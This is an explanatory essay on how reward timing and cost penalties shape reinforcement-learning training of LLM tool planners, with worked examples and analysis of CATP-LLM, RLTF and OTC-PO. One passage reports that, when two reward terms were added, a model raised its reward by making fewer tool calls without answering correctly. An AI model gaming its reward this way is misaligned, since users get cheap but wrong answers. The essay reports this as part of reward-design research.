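# Outcome-only and step-level feedback in training LLM planners: reward timing and the cost of plans

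## How a language model is trained to plan, and where cost enters the reward

An LLM planner is a large language model that does a task by choosing which outside tools to run and in what order. The tools can be search engines, code interpreters, databases or smaller models with a single job, and the sequence or graph of tool calls is the plan. Developers often train planners by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tools take time, memory and money to run, so developers have to decide whether the reward should account for the resources a plan uses. They also have to decide whether to give the model one reward after the whole plan has run (an end-of-plan reward) or a reward for each decision along the way (step-level feedback). Researchers disagree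 about whether end-of-plan rewards, in themselves, teach planners to get good results with plans that use more resources than necessary.

*OpenAGI* (Ge, Hua and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this arrangement. An LLM read a task in plain language and wrote a plan, which specialised models for deblurring, captioning, translation and similar jobs carried out. A measure of how well the task had gone then served as the LLM's training signal. The team made the tasks by degrading ordinary datasets, for instance by blurring the images or lowering their resolution, so that a planner had to find the repairs as well as the final step. Of the 185 tasks, 68 did not reduce to a single sequence of steps, so a plan may be a graph, in which two tools can work on the same image at once.

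Planners also differ in when they choose their actions. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, call a planner open-loop if it fixes the whole sequence of actions from the starting state, and closed-loop if it picks each action after observing the current state. A coding agent that reads a file, edits it, runs a test and only then decides what to do next is closed-loop. It can still change its plan when a tool turns out to be slow or useless, whereas an open-loop planner has to anticipate that from the start.

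### One photograph, two plans

Suppose a user gives a planner a slightly blurry photograph and asks for a caption in German. The task and its numbers are invented for illustration, but the task is close to an example in *CATP-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Plan A runs an image captioner, which costs 0.06, and then a translator, which costs 0.04, for a total of 0.10. Plan B first runs super-resolution, a tool that generates a sharper version of the image and costs 0.30, and then the same two tools, for a total of 0.40. A scoring program compares each plan's caption with a reference caption and gives Plan A 0.70 out of 1 and Plan B 0.72.

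A success-only reward depends on how well the task went and ignores cost, so Plan B's reward is 0.02 higher than Plan A's even though Plan B costs four times as much. If the reward is instead half the score minus half the cost, Plan A gets 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 and Plan B gets 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16, so Plan A ranks higher.

Super-resolution is sometimes worth its cost. If another photograph were so blurred that Plan A scored only 0.40 while Plan B still scored 0.72, the same rule would give 0.15 to Plan A and 0.16 to Plan B. A planner trained to account for cost therefore has to learn when to sharpen, which is harder than learning never to do it.

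The general form of such a rule appears in Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*. Training looks for the model weights, written θ, that maximise the expected task reward minus a multiple of the cost:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number λ sets how much quality must rise to justify one more unit of cost. At λ = 0, only success counts. The half-and-half rule for the photograph is equivalent to λ = 1, since halving both terms doesn't change the ranking of plans. Plan B scores 0.02 higher than Plan A but costs 0.30 more, so Plan A becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 0.02/0.30, or about 0.067. Once λ exceeds 7, a planner would do best to call no tools and return nothing, because a score of zero at a cost of zero then beats Plan A. The formula sets no minimum quality. By contrast,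 *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as efficient only if its results stay acceptable, and then compares costs at similar quality, or quality at a fixed budget.

Papers define "cost" differently. For Xu and colleagues, it can mean the number of calls, the delay, the fees or even the risk. Yang and colleagues add up the costs of generating tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), using tools, maintaining the agent's memory and retrying after failures. Reducing one of these quantities may not reduce the others. For example, running two tools at the same time shortens the wait but still incurs both fees. A planner trained to reduce delay may therefore learn different habits from one trained to reduce fees, even on the same tasks.

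The cost of running agents is no longer small. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents used about a thousand times as many tokens on a benchmark of real software problems as chat about code did. They also found that token use could differ thirtyfold between two runs of the same task, and that runs that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate.

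### From a reward to a changed model

During training the model acts as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far in a task. A trajectory is one complete attempt at the task, with all its decisions, tool calls and results. Xu and colleagues write it as τ, a list that pairs each action with its feedback and ends in a final answer.

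In Plan A, the first action is calling the captioner, and its feedback is an English caption. The second action is calling the translator, which returns German text. The planner then gives that text to the user.

The return from any point in a trajectory is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. (Many textbook definitions also include a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but it makes little difference in a plan of three calls.) With an end-of-plan reward, every reward but the last is zero, so the return is the same from every point in the plan. For Plan B under the half-and-half rule, the return is 0.16 both before and after the super-resolution call.

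Policy-gradient training uses returns to adjust the weights directly. The simplest method, REINFORCE, estimates how the expected reward *J* changes with the weights. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, gives the rule as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\cdot R(\tau)\Big)$$

Here π is the policy and *s* is the situation in which the model took action *a*. The term with the logarithm gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the return *R*(τ) sets how far to move them. The algorithm samples some trajectories, computes this product for every action in them, and moves the weights a small step along the average.

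Both photograph plans have positive returns under the half-and-half rule, so REINFORCE with raw returns would make both more likely, though it would push Plan A harder than Plan B. Training is steadier if we subtract a baseline, such as the average return for the task, and scale the update by the difference. This difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action or a trajectory did than the baseline. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

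Subtracting a baseline still doesn't show which decision led to the result. Working that out is called credit assignment. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common older algorithm, approaches this by training a second network to predict the return from each point in the text, so that each token can have its own advantage. Zhang notes that such a network is hard to train well when it has to process thousands of tokens and produce one reliable number.

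### One number for the whole trajectory

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does away with the second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced it. For each task the algorithm samples a group of *G* trajectories, scores them, and measures each against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

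The reward of trajectory *i* is *r* with the subscript *i*, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subscript *t*, which counts tokens, appears only on the left side of the formula, so every token in the trajectory gets the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason, points out that this is true whatever the token contributed to the result.

In a group of four attempts at the photograph, two follow Plan A and two follow Plan B. The success-only reward is 0.70 for each Plan A attempt and 0.72 for each Plan B attempt. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so each Plan A attempt gets an advantage of −1 and each Plan B attempt gets +1. With the half-and-half reward, the mean is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.07, and each Plan A attempt gets +1 while each Plan B attempt gets −1.

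Dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial gain of 0.02 in caption quality count as much as a gap of 0.14, so the push is the same size in both cases. If the group also contained a few outright failures, the standard deviation would be larger and the 0.02 gain would count for almost nothing.

The single number also rewards or penalizes some decisions for the cost of others. Under the half-and-half reward, the captioner call in Plan B gets −1 because it follows an expensive super-resolution call, while the captioner call in Plan A gets +1 for doing the same job. This tends to even out over many samples, because anything else the model might have done after super-resolution would have carried the same cost. With only a few samples, it adds noise, which grows with the length of the plan.

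Zhang says typical agent trajectories run ten to a hundred turns or more, often with over 100,000 tokens. With a single pass-or-fail reward, one wrong tool call at the third turn can penalize dozens of sound later calls just as much. Using a scaling argument rather than a measurement, he roughly estimates that spreading this reward over 100 turns makes each action's signal-to-noise ratio about a hundred times worse than in a single-turn problem. Zhang also grants that giving every action the same reward works reasonably well on shorter problems, and a plan of three calls is very short.

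GRPO can also use step-level feedback. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model scores every step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from that token onwards. This version beat the one with a single final score on two mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may not come from the earlier feedback, because the step scores also carried information about individual steps that a single score for the whole solution did not.

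### What "outcome" and "process" run together

*DeepSeekMath* calls its two versions outcome supervision and process supervision, and most of the literature has kept these terms, though not always with the same meanings. In *DeepSeekMath*, the outcome reward is a graded score from a trained model. In *VeriGate* (2026), which also builds on GRPO, it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Neither usage settles whether an "outcome" could include cost. Someone who designs a reward chooses what it measures (success, cost or the usefulness of a step), how finely it is graded, and when the model receives it. These three choices can vary separately.

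| What the reward measures | How finely it grades | When it arrives | Result for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Pass or fail | End of plan | Both captions pass, so the plans tie |
| Success | Score from 0 to 1 | End of plan | 0.70 against 0.72: Plan B wins |
| Success and cost | Half score minus half cost | End of plan | 0.30 against 0.16: Plan A wins |
| Success and cost | Half score minus half cost | Cost after each call, score at the end | Totals of 0.30 and 0.16 again: Plan A wins |
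| Usefulness of each step | A judge's verdict on each call | After each call | Depends on whether the judge thinks a gain of 0.02 justifies super-resolution |

*VeriGate* notes that when every trajectory in a GRPO group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A pass-or-fail reward would therefore not push the model towards Plan B or away from it. If the model already had a habit of sharpening every image, a group like this one would not change it. A finer score is needed for Plan B to earn the higher reward, and a penalty for cost is needed for it to earn the lower one. In both cases the model can receive the reward at the very end.

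Subtracting each tool's cost when it runs leaves a plan's total reward unchanged but changes the returns at intermediate steps. Plan B's return is 0.16 before the super-resolution call and 0.31 after it, because the later return no longer includes the 0.15 deduction for that call (half of 0.30). The theory of reward shaping covers when such a change leaves the best plan the same. Even when it does, the timing of rewards may affect how soon a model finds that plan from a limited number of samples. Wu and colleagues built their training method on the view that a planner should get feedback on cost at every decision.

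## The view that the planner must see the cost at every decision

Wu and colleagues argue that a planner needs to know at each decision how much its plan has cost so far, because after calling a powerful, costly tool it may have to avoid other costly tools to keep the total affordable. They describe earlier reinforcement-learning methods as coarse-grained because the model gets no feedback until the whole plan has run. They argue that this delay can mislead the model into pursuing task performance with plans that cost too much. To test the idea, they compare their system, CATP-LLM, with the training method that came with OpenAGI.

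### Training on the finished plan

Ge and colleagues call that method Reinforcement Learning from Task Feedback, or RLTF. It starts with a model that has already learned from hand-made example plans. The model writes a complete plan, OpenAGI runs it, and the task score is the only reward. REINFORCE then updates the model, using the moving average of earlier rewards as the baseline. It treats the whole plan as a single action, so every tool in the plan gets the same credit or blame. Ge and colleagues also restrict the model's output to the names of real tools, and each tool must accept the kind of data that the previous one produces.

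Suppose the baseline is 0.71 when the model tries the two plans for the blurry photograph. With a success-only reward, Plan B (sharpen, caption, translate) gets an advantage of 0.01 and Plan A (caption, translate) gets −0.01. Unlike GRPO, RLTF doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so it would favour the longer plan only slightly.

Late feedback did improve these planners' task performance. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, averaged 0.297 on new tasks after learning from the example plans and 0.374 after RLTF, about the same as the 0.377 GPT-3.5 averaged with a few examples in its prompt. But Ge and colleagues rewarded only task performance, so their results don't show whether a late reward that includes cost would produce high-cost plans.

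### Writing plans and reading prices

CATP-LLM represents a plan as a string of tokens. Each tool has its own token, and so does each dependency, which is a source a tool can take input from. The string for Plan A consists of a start marker, the captioner with a dependency on the user's photograph, the translator with a dependency on the captioner, and an end marker. Two tools can depend on the same source, so the string can also represent a plan with branches that run at the same time.

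One output layer of the model chooses the next tool or ends the plan, and another chooses that tool's dependencies. Rules block impossible choices, such as taking input from a tool that isn't in the plan.

Before it starts planning, the model also receives a kind of price list. A fixed price for each tool wouldn't be enough, since a large image takes longer to process than a small one. Wu and colleagues therefore ran every tool on simulated inputs of different sizes and recorded the time and memory it used. They sorted the sizes into four levels and stored a cost for each tool at each level. A small trainable network turns these costs into vectors that the language model can read. It also adds a term that marks which level matters most for the current task:

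$$v_{i-1} = \cos\frac{\pi(i-l)}{2k}$$

In this formula, *l* is the size level of the current input, *i* is the level that a stored cost belongs to, and *k* is the number of levels. The term equals 1 for the matching level and falls to 0.38 for a level three steps away.

At every decision, the model has the price list and the tokens of the plan so far. It could in principle add up its spending from these, even if the reward came only at the end. Step-level feedback adds a direct signal of the running cost, so the model doesn't have to learn to do the addition.

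### A charge after each action

During training, Wu and colleagues run unfinished plans to measure what they cost. They can't score an unfinished plan in the same way, because it may not have produced the right kind of output yet. After super-resolution alone, the photograph task has a sharper image but no caption. The reward for action *i* is therefore a charge for cost, with a task score added when the model ends the plan:

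$$r_i = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,C(p_i), & \text{if the plan continues}\\[2pt] \alpha\,P(p_i)-(1-\alpha)\,C(p_i), & \text{if the plan ends}\end{cases}$$

*P* is the task score, *C* is the execution cost, and *pᵢ* is the plan up to and including that action. The weight α balances score against cost, and Wu and colleagues normally set it to 0.5. Read literally, *C* is the cost of the whole plan so far, so the rule counts the cost of early tools more than once. The examples below count each tool's cost once, when the tool runs.

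Step-level costs are fairly easy to collect. In this work, a plan's cost is the sum of its tools' costs, so a program could run the finished plan once and measure each tool's cost, without anyone having to judge whether a step was useful.

The model learns from these rewards through a decision transformer, a method from 2021 that treats reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. Training begins with a fixed collection of plans and their rewards. For every decision in a plan, the program computes the return from that point. The model then learns to predict the next action from the recent returns, states and actions:

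$$\text{LLM}\big(a_i \mid \mathcal{I};\ R_{i-w}, s_{i-w}, a_{i-w},\dots,R_i,s_i\big)$$

$\mathcal{I}$ stands for the task and the price list, *R* for a return, *s* for the plan so far, *a* for an action, and *w* for the number of previous steps the model can use.

A decision transformer learns which actions go with which returns, in good and bad plans alike, whereas REINFORCE pushes the model towards high-scoring plans. To get a good plan for a new task, the user asks for a high return. Wu and colleagues ask for the highest return found in the training plans.

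The timing of the reward changes the returns that the model learns from. These are the returns for Plan B under the half-and-half rule:

| Point in Plan B | Whole reward at the end | Each tool charged when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before super-resolution | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Before the captioner | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Before the translator | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Before the plan ends | 0.16 | 0.36 |

In the right-hand column, the return rises as the plan spends money. Just before the translator runs, it has risen by 0.18, half of the 0.36 that super-resolution and the captioner cost. A model with access to the start of the plan can calculate the spending from that rise. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) gives a similar account of decision transformers in tasks with positive rewards, where the return falls step by step and so indicates how far the model is from its target. In the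 middle column, the return never changes, so it gives no information about spending.

However, the two columns agree in the first row, and the costly decision in the photograph task, whether to sharpen, comes first. A target return of 0.30 would direct the planner to Plan A under either timing. Deducting each tool's cost as it runs gives the planner new information only about later decisions.

The account of how the trained planner uses returns is also incomplete. A decision transformer normally subtracts each reward from its target return as it goes. Wu and colleagues describe running unfinished plans during training, but for new tasks they explain only how they set the first target, not how the planner updates it. If the target stayed fixed while the model wrote a new plan, any benefit from the changing returns would have to come from what the model learned in training.

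### Constant returns in games and simulated robots

The problem with constant returns also arises outside tool use. In *Towards Long-delayed Sparsity*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested it on decision transformers that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. They moved all the reward in each recorded trajectory to the last step. This changed the timing of the rewards but not their total, so it tests timing more cleanly than most experiments with language models do.

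The average score in Qbert fell from 2,216 to 224, and in Pong from 19 to −21, about the worst score possible. Zhu and colleagues explain that when nearly all the returns in a trajectory are identical, the model tends to ignore them and copy the actions in its data. They then trained a second model to spread the final reward over the earlier steps. With these rewards, the score rose to 3,251 in Qbert and 11 in Pong.

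Delaying the reward mattered much less for the simulated robots. It lowered the score by about 13 percent on one of the four tasks and made almost no difference or helped slightly on the other three. In one of those three, the model's attention weights showed that it chose movements mostly from the robot's current and previous states and made little use of the returns.

These results support Wu and colleagues' choice to penalize tool use early for a decision transformer, but they don't show that other algorithms need early penalties. An Atari game is far longer than a plan with a few tool calls, so the loss for a tool planner could be much smaller.

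### What a plan costs in OpenCATP

Wu and colleagues built a dataset called OpenCATP to compare planners. It has 87 sequential tasks from OpenAGI and 24 new non-sequential tasks that require more than one output, such as a repaired photograph and a description of it. Each task has 100 samples of different sizes. The planner can use ten open-source models as tools, including a captioner, a translator, an object detector and several models that repair images.

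The price of a tool depends on how long it runs and how much memory it uses. Wu and colleagues based their pricing on cloud services that charge for each run of a function, and they priced GPU memory at three times the rate of ordinary memory. On average, object detection takes about 176 milliseconds and 449 megabytes of GPU memory, while deblurring takes about 667 milliseconds and 3,498 megabytes.

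In the formula, the price per megabyte also rises with the memory needed to load a tool, so doubling that memory makes this part of the price roughly four times as high for the same running time. The dollar figures are useful for comparing plans within OpenCATP, but they aren't a good guide to what a cloud company would charge.

A single measure, Quality of Plan or QoP, combines the task score and the price:

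$$\text{QoP}=\alpha P-(1-\alpha)C$$

Wu and colleagues first rescale the scores and prices to cover similar ranges. Their published averages imply that a price of about $0.57 counts as 1 on the cost scale. With α at 0.5, each extra cent must raise the task score by about 0.018 to be worthwhile.

For the main comparison, they trained CATP-LLM from Llama2-7B, a fairly small open model. They generated 1,200 sequential and 780 non-sequential training plans by searching a graph of compatible tools. They left out tools irrelevant to the task and discarded plans that wouldn't run. Training on one GPU took 9.5 hours for sequential plans and 6.2 hours for non-sequential ones. They tested the planners on tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

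### RLTF's expensive plans

The table gives the average task score, price and QoP for four planners. Instruction fine-tuning trains Llama2-7B to imitate example plans, without any reward. HYDRA prompts GPT-4 to write code that calls the tools, with no training on these tasks.

| Planner | Sequential: score | Price | QoP | Non-sequential: score | Price | QoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | 0.634 | $0.210 | 0.131 | 0.346 | $0.186 | 0.008 |
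| RLTF | 0.715 | $0.200 | 0.181 | 0.401 | $0.188 | 0.034 |
| HYDRA with GPT-4 | 0.610 | $0.054 | 0.256 | 0.337 | $0.077 | 0.099 |
| CATP-LLM | 0.681 | $0.090 | 0.261 | 0.585 | $0.114 | 0.192 |

On the sequential tasks, RLTF scored slightly higher than CATP-LLM, but its plans cost more than twice as much. Wu and colleagues attribute this to RLTF's late feedback. They trained RLTF on QoP instead of Ge and colleagues' original success-only reward, so its final reward already included the plan's cost. Since both planners' rewards took cost into account, the claim is about when a planner gets feedback on cost.

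This makes the result harder to interpret as a preference for performance over cost. RLTF's plans cost 11 cents more than CATP-LLM's. Under the QoP rule, they needed to score about 0.19 higher to justify the extra cost, but they scored only 0.034 higher. RLTF's reward would therefore have ranked CATP-LLM's plans well above RLTF's, but training failed to find better plans.

The high prices may have come from instruction fine-tuning rather than from RLTF. The planner in the instruction fine-tuning row was trained without a reward, and its plans were the most expensive of all on the sequential tasks. In OpenAGI, RLTF starts from a model trained this way. If Wu and colleagues started from a similar model, then RLTF raised the score by 0.081 and lowered the price by a cent.

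Late feedback could still partly explain this, because a single score for the whole plan gives little help in finding which tool to drop. But RLTF and CATP-LLM also differ in ways unrelated to timing. RLTF uses REINFORCE and learns from plans that the model writes during training, so it may rarely try a low-cost plan if the model starts out favoring high-cost ones. CATP-LLM uses a decision transformer and learns from a fixed collection of plans produced by a graph search, which may include many low-cost plans from the beginning. Wu and colleagues say that they gave RLTF their plan language, but they don't mention giving it CATP-LLM's cost information.

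HYDRA's result is some evidence against the view that a planner needs cost feedback at every decision. Wu and colleagues put average tool costs in its prompt, and on sequential tasks it came within 0.005 of CATP-LLM's QoP. Its plans scored lower but were also cheaper. CATP-LLM had a clear lead on non-sequential tasks. HYDRA used GPT-4, a much stronger model than CATP-LLM's Llama2-7B, so the results don't compare training methods, but they do show that a planner can produce cheap plans from a price list alone.

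Wu and colleagues also tested CATP-LLM with other values of α, on other graphics processors and on a set of science questions. It had a higher QoP than the GPT-4 planners at every value of α. On the science questions it used 2.41 tools on average, against 3.40 for a GPT-4 planner called Chameleon, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. These tests suggest that the system works in more than one setting, but none of them compared early feedback with late feedback.

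### Removing the intermediate feedback

An ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures what changes, tests timing more directly. Without intermediate feedback, CATP-LLM scored 0.708 on the sequential tasks at a price of $0.164. With feedback, it scored 0.681 at $0.090, so the price fell by 45 percent and the score by 0.027. This was a good exchange under the QoP rule, because the score without feedback would have had to be about 0.13 higher to justify the extra 7 cents.

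This ablation is the paper's best evidence that timing matters. Both systems use a decision transformer, so the difference between REINFORCE and a decision transformer can't explain the result. The result also fits what happened in the Atari games, where a decision transformer lost useful information when its returns became constant. The ablation still isn't a perfect test, because a rule that counts the cost of early tools repeatedly also gives cost more total weight.

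Removing the price list raised spending much less. Without it, the system scored 0.654 at $0.092, so its plans were worse but only a fraction of a cent more expensive. This makes it less likely that a missing price list was the main reason for RLTF's high costs. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules that block impossible choices, only 70 percent of the plans would run.

Comparing two versions of the paper reveals a further problem with the ablation. In an earlier version, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the training plans. In the final version, published in October 2025 at the computer vision conference ICCV, they searched a graph instead. The full system's result changed from 0.661 at $0.079 to 0.681 at $0.090, but the results for all three reduced systems stayed the same after rounding.

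That would be a strange coincidence if the team had retrained and retested the reduced systems. Even the GPT-4 planners, which involve no training, got different scores in the two versions, so the test conditions had probably changed as well. The final table may therefore compare a new version of the full system with old versions of the reduced ones. The earlier table doesn't have this problem, and it shows effects in the same direction. Removing the intermediate feedback raised the score from 0.661 to 0.708 and roughly doubled the price, from $0.079 to $0.164.

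Neither version reports repeated training runs or error bars, so it's hard to know how much the results would vary by chance. The changes between versions give a rough sense of scale, with RLTF's sequential score moving from 0.694 to 0.715 and its price from $0.175 to $0.200. That change in score is almost as large as some of the differences between planners, so small advantages in score may not be reliable. The price differences between planners are several times larger than the change in price, so I expect at least their direction to stay the same in repeated runs.

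### Planners that cost more and did worse

On the non-sequential tasks, RLTF's plans scored lower than CATP-LLM's (0.401 against 0.585) and cost more ($0.188 against $0.114). Wu and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit these tasks well, because a planner that overspent to improve performance should at least have performed well.

The scoring rule could also explain the result. When a task requires two outputs and a plan produces only one, the missing output scores zero, which halves the average. On tasks that required only text outputs, RLTF scored 0.323 and CATP-LLM scored 0.641, almost twice as much. We would expect this if RLTF's planner usually produced one of the two outputs and did that part about as well as CATP-LLM. The published averages can't confirm this, but they seem to fit incomplete plans better than overspending. On tasks that required both an image and text, the gap was much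 smaller, with RLTF scoring 0.478 and CATP-LLM 0.528, and RLTF's plans still cost 9 cents more.

CATP-LLM's plans were also faster, averaging 0.73 seconds against 1.98 for RLTF, probably in part because they run branches in parallel. The reward doesn't directly encourage this, because it uses the plan's price, which adds up the cost of every tool whether or not the tools run in parallel. The speed may come more from the branching plans in the training data and the choice of cheaper tools than from feedback about cost.

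### Whether past spending should change the next choice

Whether a planner should spend less after it has already spent a lot, as Wu and colleagues originally argued, depends on how the reward treats cost. QoP subtracts a fixed share of the total price, so money already spent doesn't affect whether the next tool is worth buying. After super-resolution in Plan B, the captioner still costs 0.06, which takes 0.03 off the reward, and the task fails without a caption. The planner should therefore call the captioner whether it has spent 0.30 or nothing.

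Later work on choosing tools makes the same point in a general form. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, studied how many tools to give an agent from a ranked list before any of them run. Their payoff is the value of the task minus λ times the total cost of the tools. If the choice is between stopping now and adding just one more tool, it pays to add tool *j* when

$$\frac{V_{t+1}-V_t}{c_j}\ \ge\ \lambda$$

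*Vₜ* is the expected value of the task with the first *t* tools, and *c* is the cost of the next tool. The cost of the earlier tools doesn't appear because it is the same whether the agent stops or continues.

Earlier choices still matter under this rule, but only through what they achieve. If the tools already chosen are enough for the task, another one adds nothing and isn't worth using, however low its cost. For example, sharpening a photograph might make it clear enough that deblurring is unnecessary, regardless of how much the sharpening cost.

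Feng and colleagues trained a small separate model to decide when to stop, without changing the language model. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, it reduced the number of information-gathering tools offered to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with a similar success rate. Offering tools is a different problem from writing a plan, so this result doesn't test CATP-LLM. The reasoning about past costs applies to both problems, as long as the reward subtracts an amount proportional to cost.

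With a fixed budget, the planner would need to track the cost so far and look ahead before choosing a tool. If the photograph plan could cost no more than 0.35, for example, sharpening the image with super-resolution would leave only 0.05, too little for the captioner. Wu and colleagues' concern about unaffordable costs fits this situation well, but the reward they trained on has no such limit. Under that reward, the planner needs to know what each remaining tool would cost and how much it would add to the result, and the price list already gives the costs.

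## The view that one final score is enough if it includes the cost

A planner that can read prices from a list may not need a reward at every decision. Some researchers hold that a single reward at the end of the plan is enough, as long as it accounts for cost. On this view, planners overspend because their developers rewarded only success, and the remedy is to include cost in the reward while still giving it at the end.

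An end-of-plan reward is simple to build. A program runs the plan, checks the answer, counts the tool calls or adds up the fees, and returns one number. Nobody has to judge whether each step was useful. That can be hard to tell at the time, since a search that finds nothing may still rule out a wrong answer. The reward also leaves the model free to find a plan its developers didn't expect.

Some costs are easiest to measure once the whole plan has run. Suppose a planner has to repair a photograph, which takes three seconds, and also describe it, which takes two. The tools' running times add up to five seconds, but if the two tasks run in parallel, the user waits only three.

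The RLTF planner poses a problem for this view, because its plans were expensive even though its final reward included cost. Defenders of the view therefore need examples of late rewards that did reduce cost.

### A target number of calls for each question

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, studied models that answer questions with the help of a search engine or a code interpreter. They argue that training for correct answers alone leads models to use tools for things the models could work out themselves, a habit they call cognitive offloading. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), gives one reward at the end of each trajectory, and a correct answer gets a larger reward if the model made fewer tool calls.

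The right number of calls depends on both the question and the model, because a model that already knows a fact doesn't need to look it up. Wang and colleagues assume that each pair of question and model has a smallest number of calls that leads to a correct answer. They can't know this number in advance, so they estimate it from the group of trajectories that GRPO already samples for each question. OTC-PO sets the target *n* to the lowest number of calls among the correct trajectories, and lowers *n* if the model later succeeds with fewer. Wang and colleagues found that training was more stable with this running minimum than with a fresh minimum for each group.

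If a trajectory uses *m* calls, its efficiency term, slightly simplified from their notation, is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 1, & n=0,\ m=0\\[2pt] \cos\dfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}, & n=0,\ m>0\\[6pt] \sin\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n}, & n>0\end{cases}$$

The constant *c* is the maximum number of calls that the developers allow. The term equals 1 when a trajectory matches the target and shrinks as it goes further over. The final reward multiplies this term by a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

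$$r = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_{\text{correct}}$$

Wang and colleagues normally set the scaling factor α to 1. Because the scores are multiplied, a wrong answer gets no reward however few calls it used, and a correct answer always gets some. A rule that subtracts cost doesn't guarantee this. In the photograph task, when λ was high enough, calling no tools and returning nothing got the highest reward.

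Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two terms, and found that the model could increase its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. With the cosine formula and *c* = 4, an answer without any search gets 1 for efficiency, right or wrong, while an answer after four searches gets 0.5. When the terms are added, four searches increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, but on the questions in this study, even the models that searched freely were right less than half the time.

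A version for PPO uses the cosine formula for every question, as if the target were always zero calls. PPO samples only one attempt per question in each update, so it has no group from which to take a minimum. Attempts with fewer calls still earn a higher reward, but an attempt at a question that needs two searches can never earn the full reward.

### Four attempts at one question

Suppose the model may search up to four times, and GRPO samples four attempts at the same question. The lowest number of searches in a correct attempt is one, so *n* = 1.

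| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Advantage, success-only reward | OTC-PO reward | Advantage, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Correct | 0.58 | sin(π/2) = 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Second | 2 | Correct | 0.58 | sin(2π/3) = 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Third | 4 | Correct | 0.58 | sin(4π/5) = 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Fourth | 0 | Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.60 |

A success-only reward pushes the model equally towards all three correct attempts, including the one with four searches. OTC-PO pushes it most towards the attempt with one search and hardly pushes it towards or away from the one with four. Guessing without a search is the worst choice under both rewards.

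Now suppose the model could answer without searching, so the fourth attempt was also correct. The target drops to zero and the cosine formula applies. The attempts with one, two and four searches receive rewards of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50, and the attempt without a search receives 1. Their advantages are 0.52, −0.33, −1.44 and 1.24. With a success-only reward, all four attempts would receive 1, and the group would provide no training signal. The efficiency term therefore matters most on questions the model already gets right, where a success-only reward has no effect on extra searches.

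In OTC-PO, how much an extra call lowers the reward depends on how many calls the question needs. A second search lowers it by 0.13 on a question that needs one, while a fourth lowers it by only 0.03 on a question that needs three. The formula also treats calls to different tools alike, so in the photograph task, super-resolution would count the same as the captioner, although it costs five times as much. Wang and colleagues chose to count calls because it is simple and works for many kinds of tools, but a developer who cares about fees would have to put prices in the formula instead.

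### Fewer searches at similar accuracy

For the search experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They compared OTC-PO with Search-R1, which trains models to search and rewards only success. Both methods give their reward at the end, so the comparison changes what the reward measures but keeps its timing the same. Each cell in the table gives the Search-R1 result first and the OTC-PO result second. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

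| Model and algorithm | NQ: accuracy | NQ: searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.403 → 0.355 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 0.279 → 0.260 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.404 → 0.444 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 0.312 → 0.365 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.449 → 0.446 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 0.380 → 0.383 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.399 → 0.444 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 0.341 → 0.366 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

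The number of searches fell in all eight comparisons, by 23 to 68 percent. Accuracy rose in five and fell in three, with the largest drop, almost five points, for the small model trained with PPO. Searches fell most for the 7B model trained with PPO, which had searched the most under Search-R1. That model searched only about half as often when trained with GRPO and the same success-only reward, so the amount of excess searching depended on the algorithm as well as the reward.

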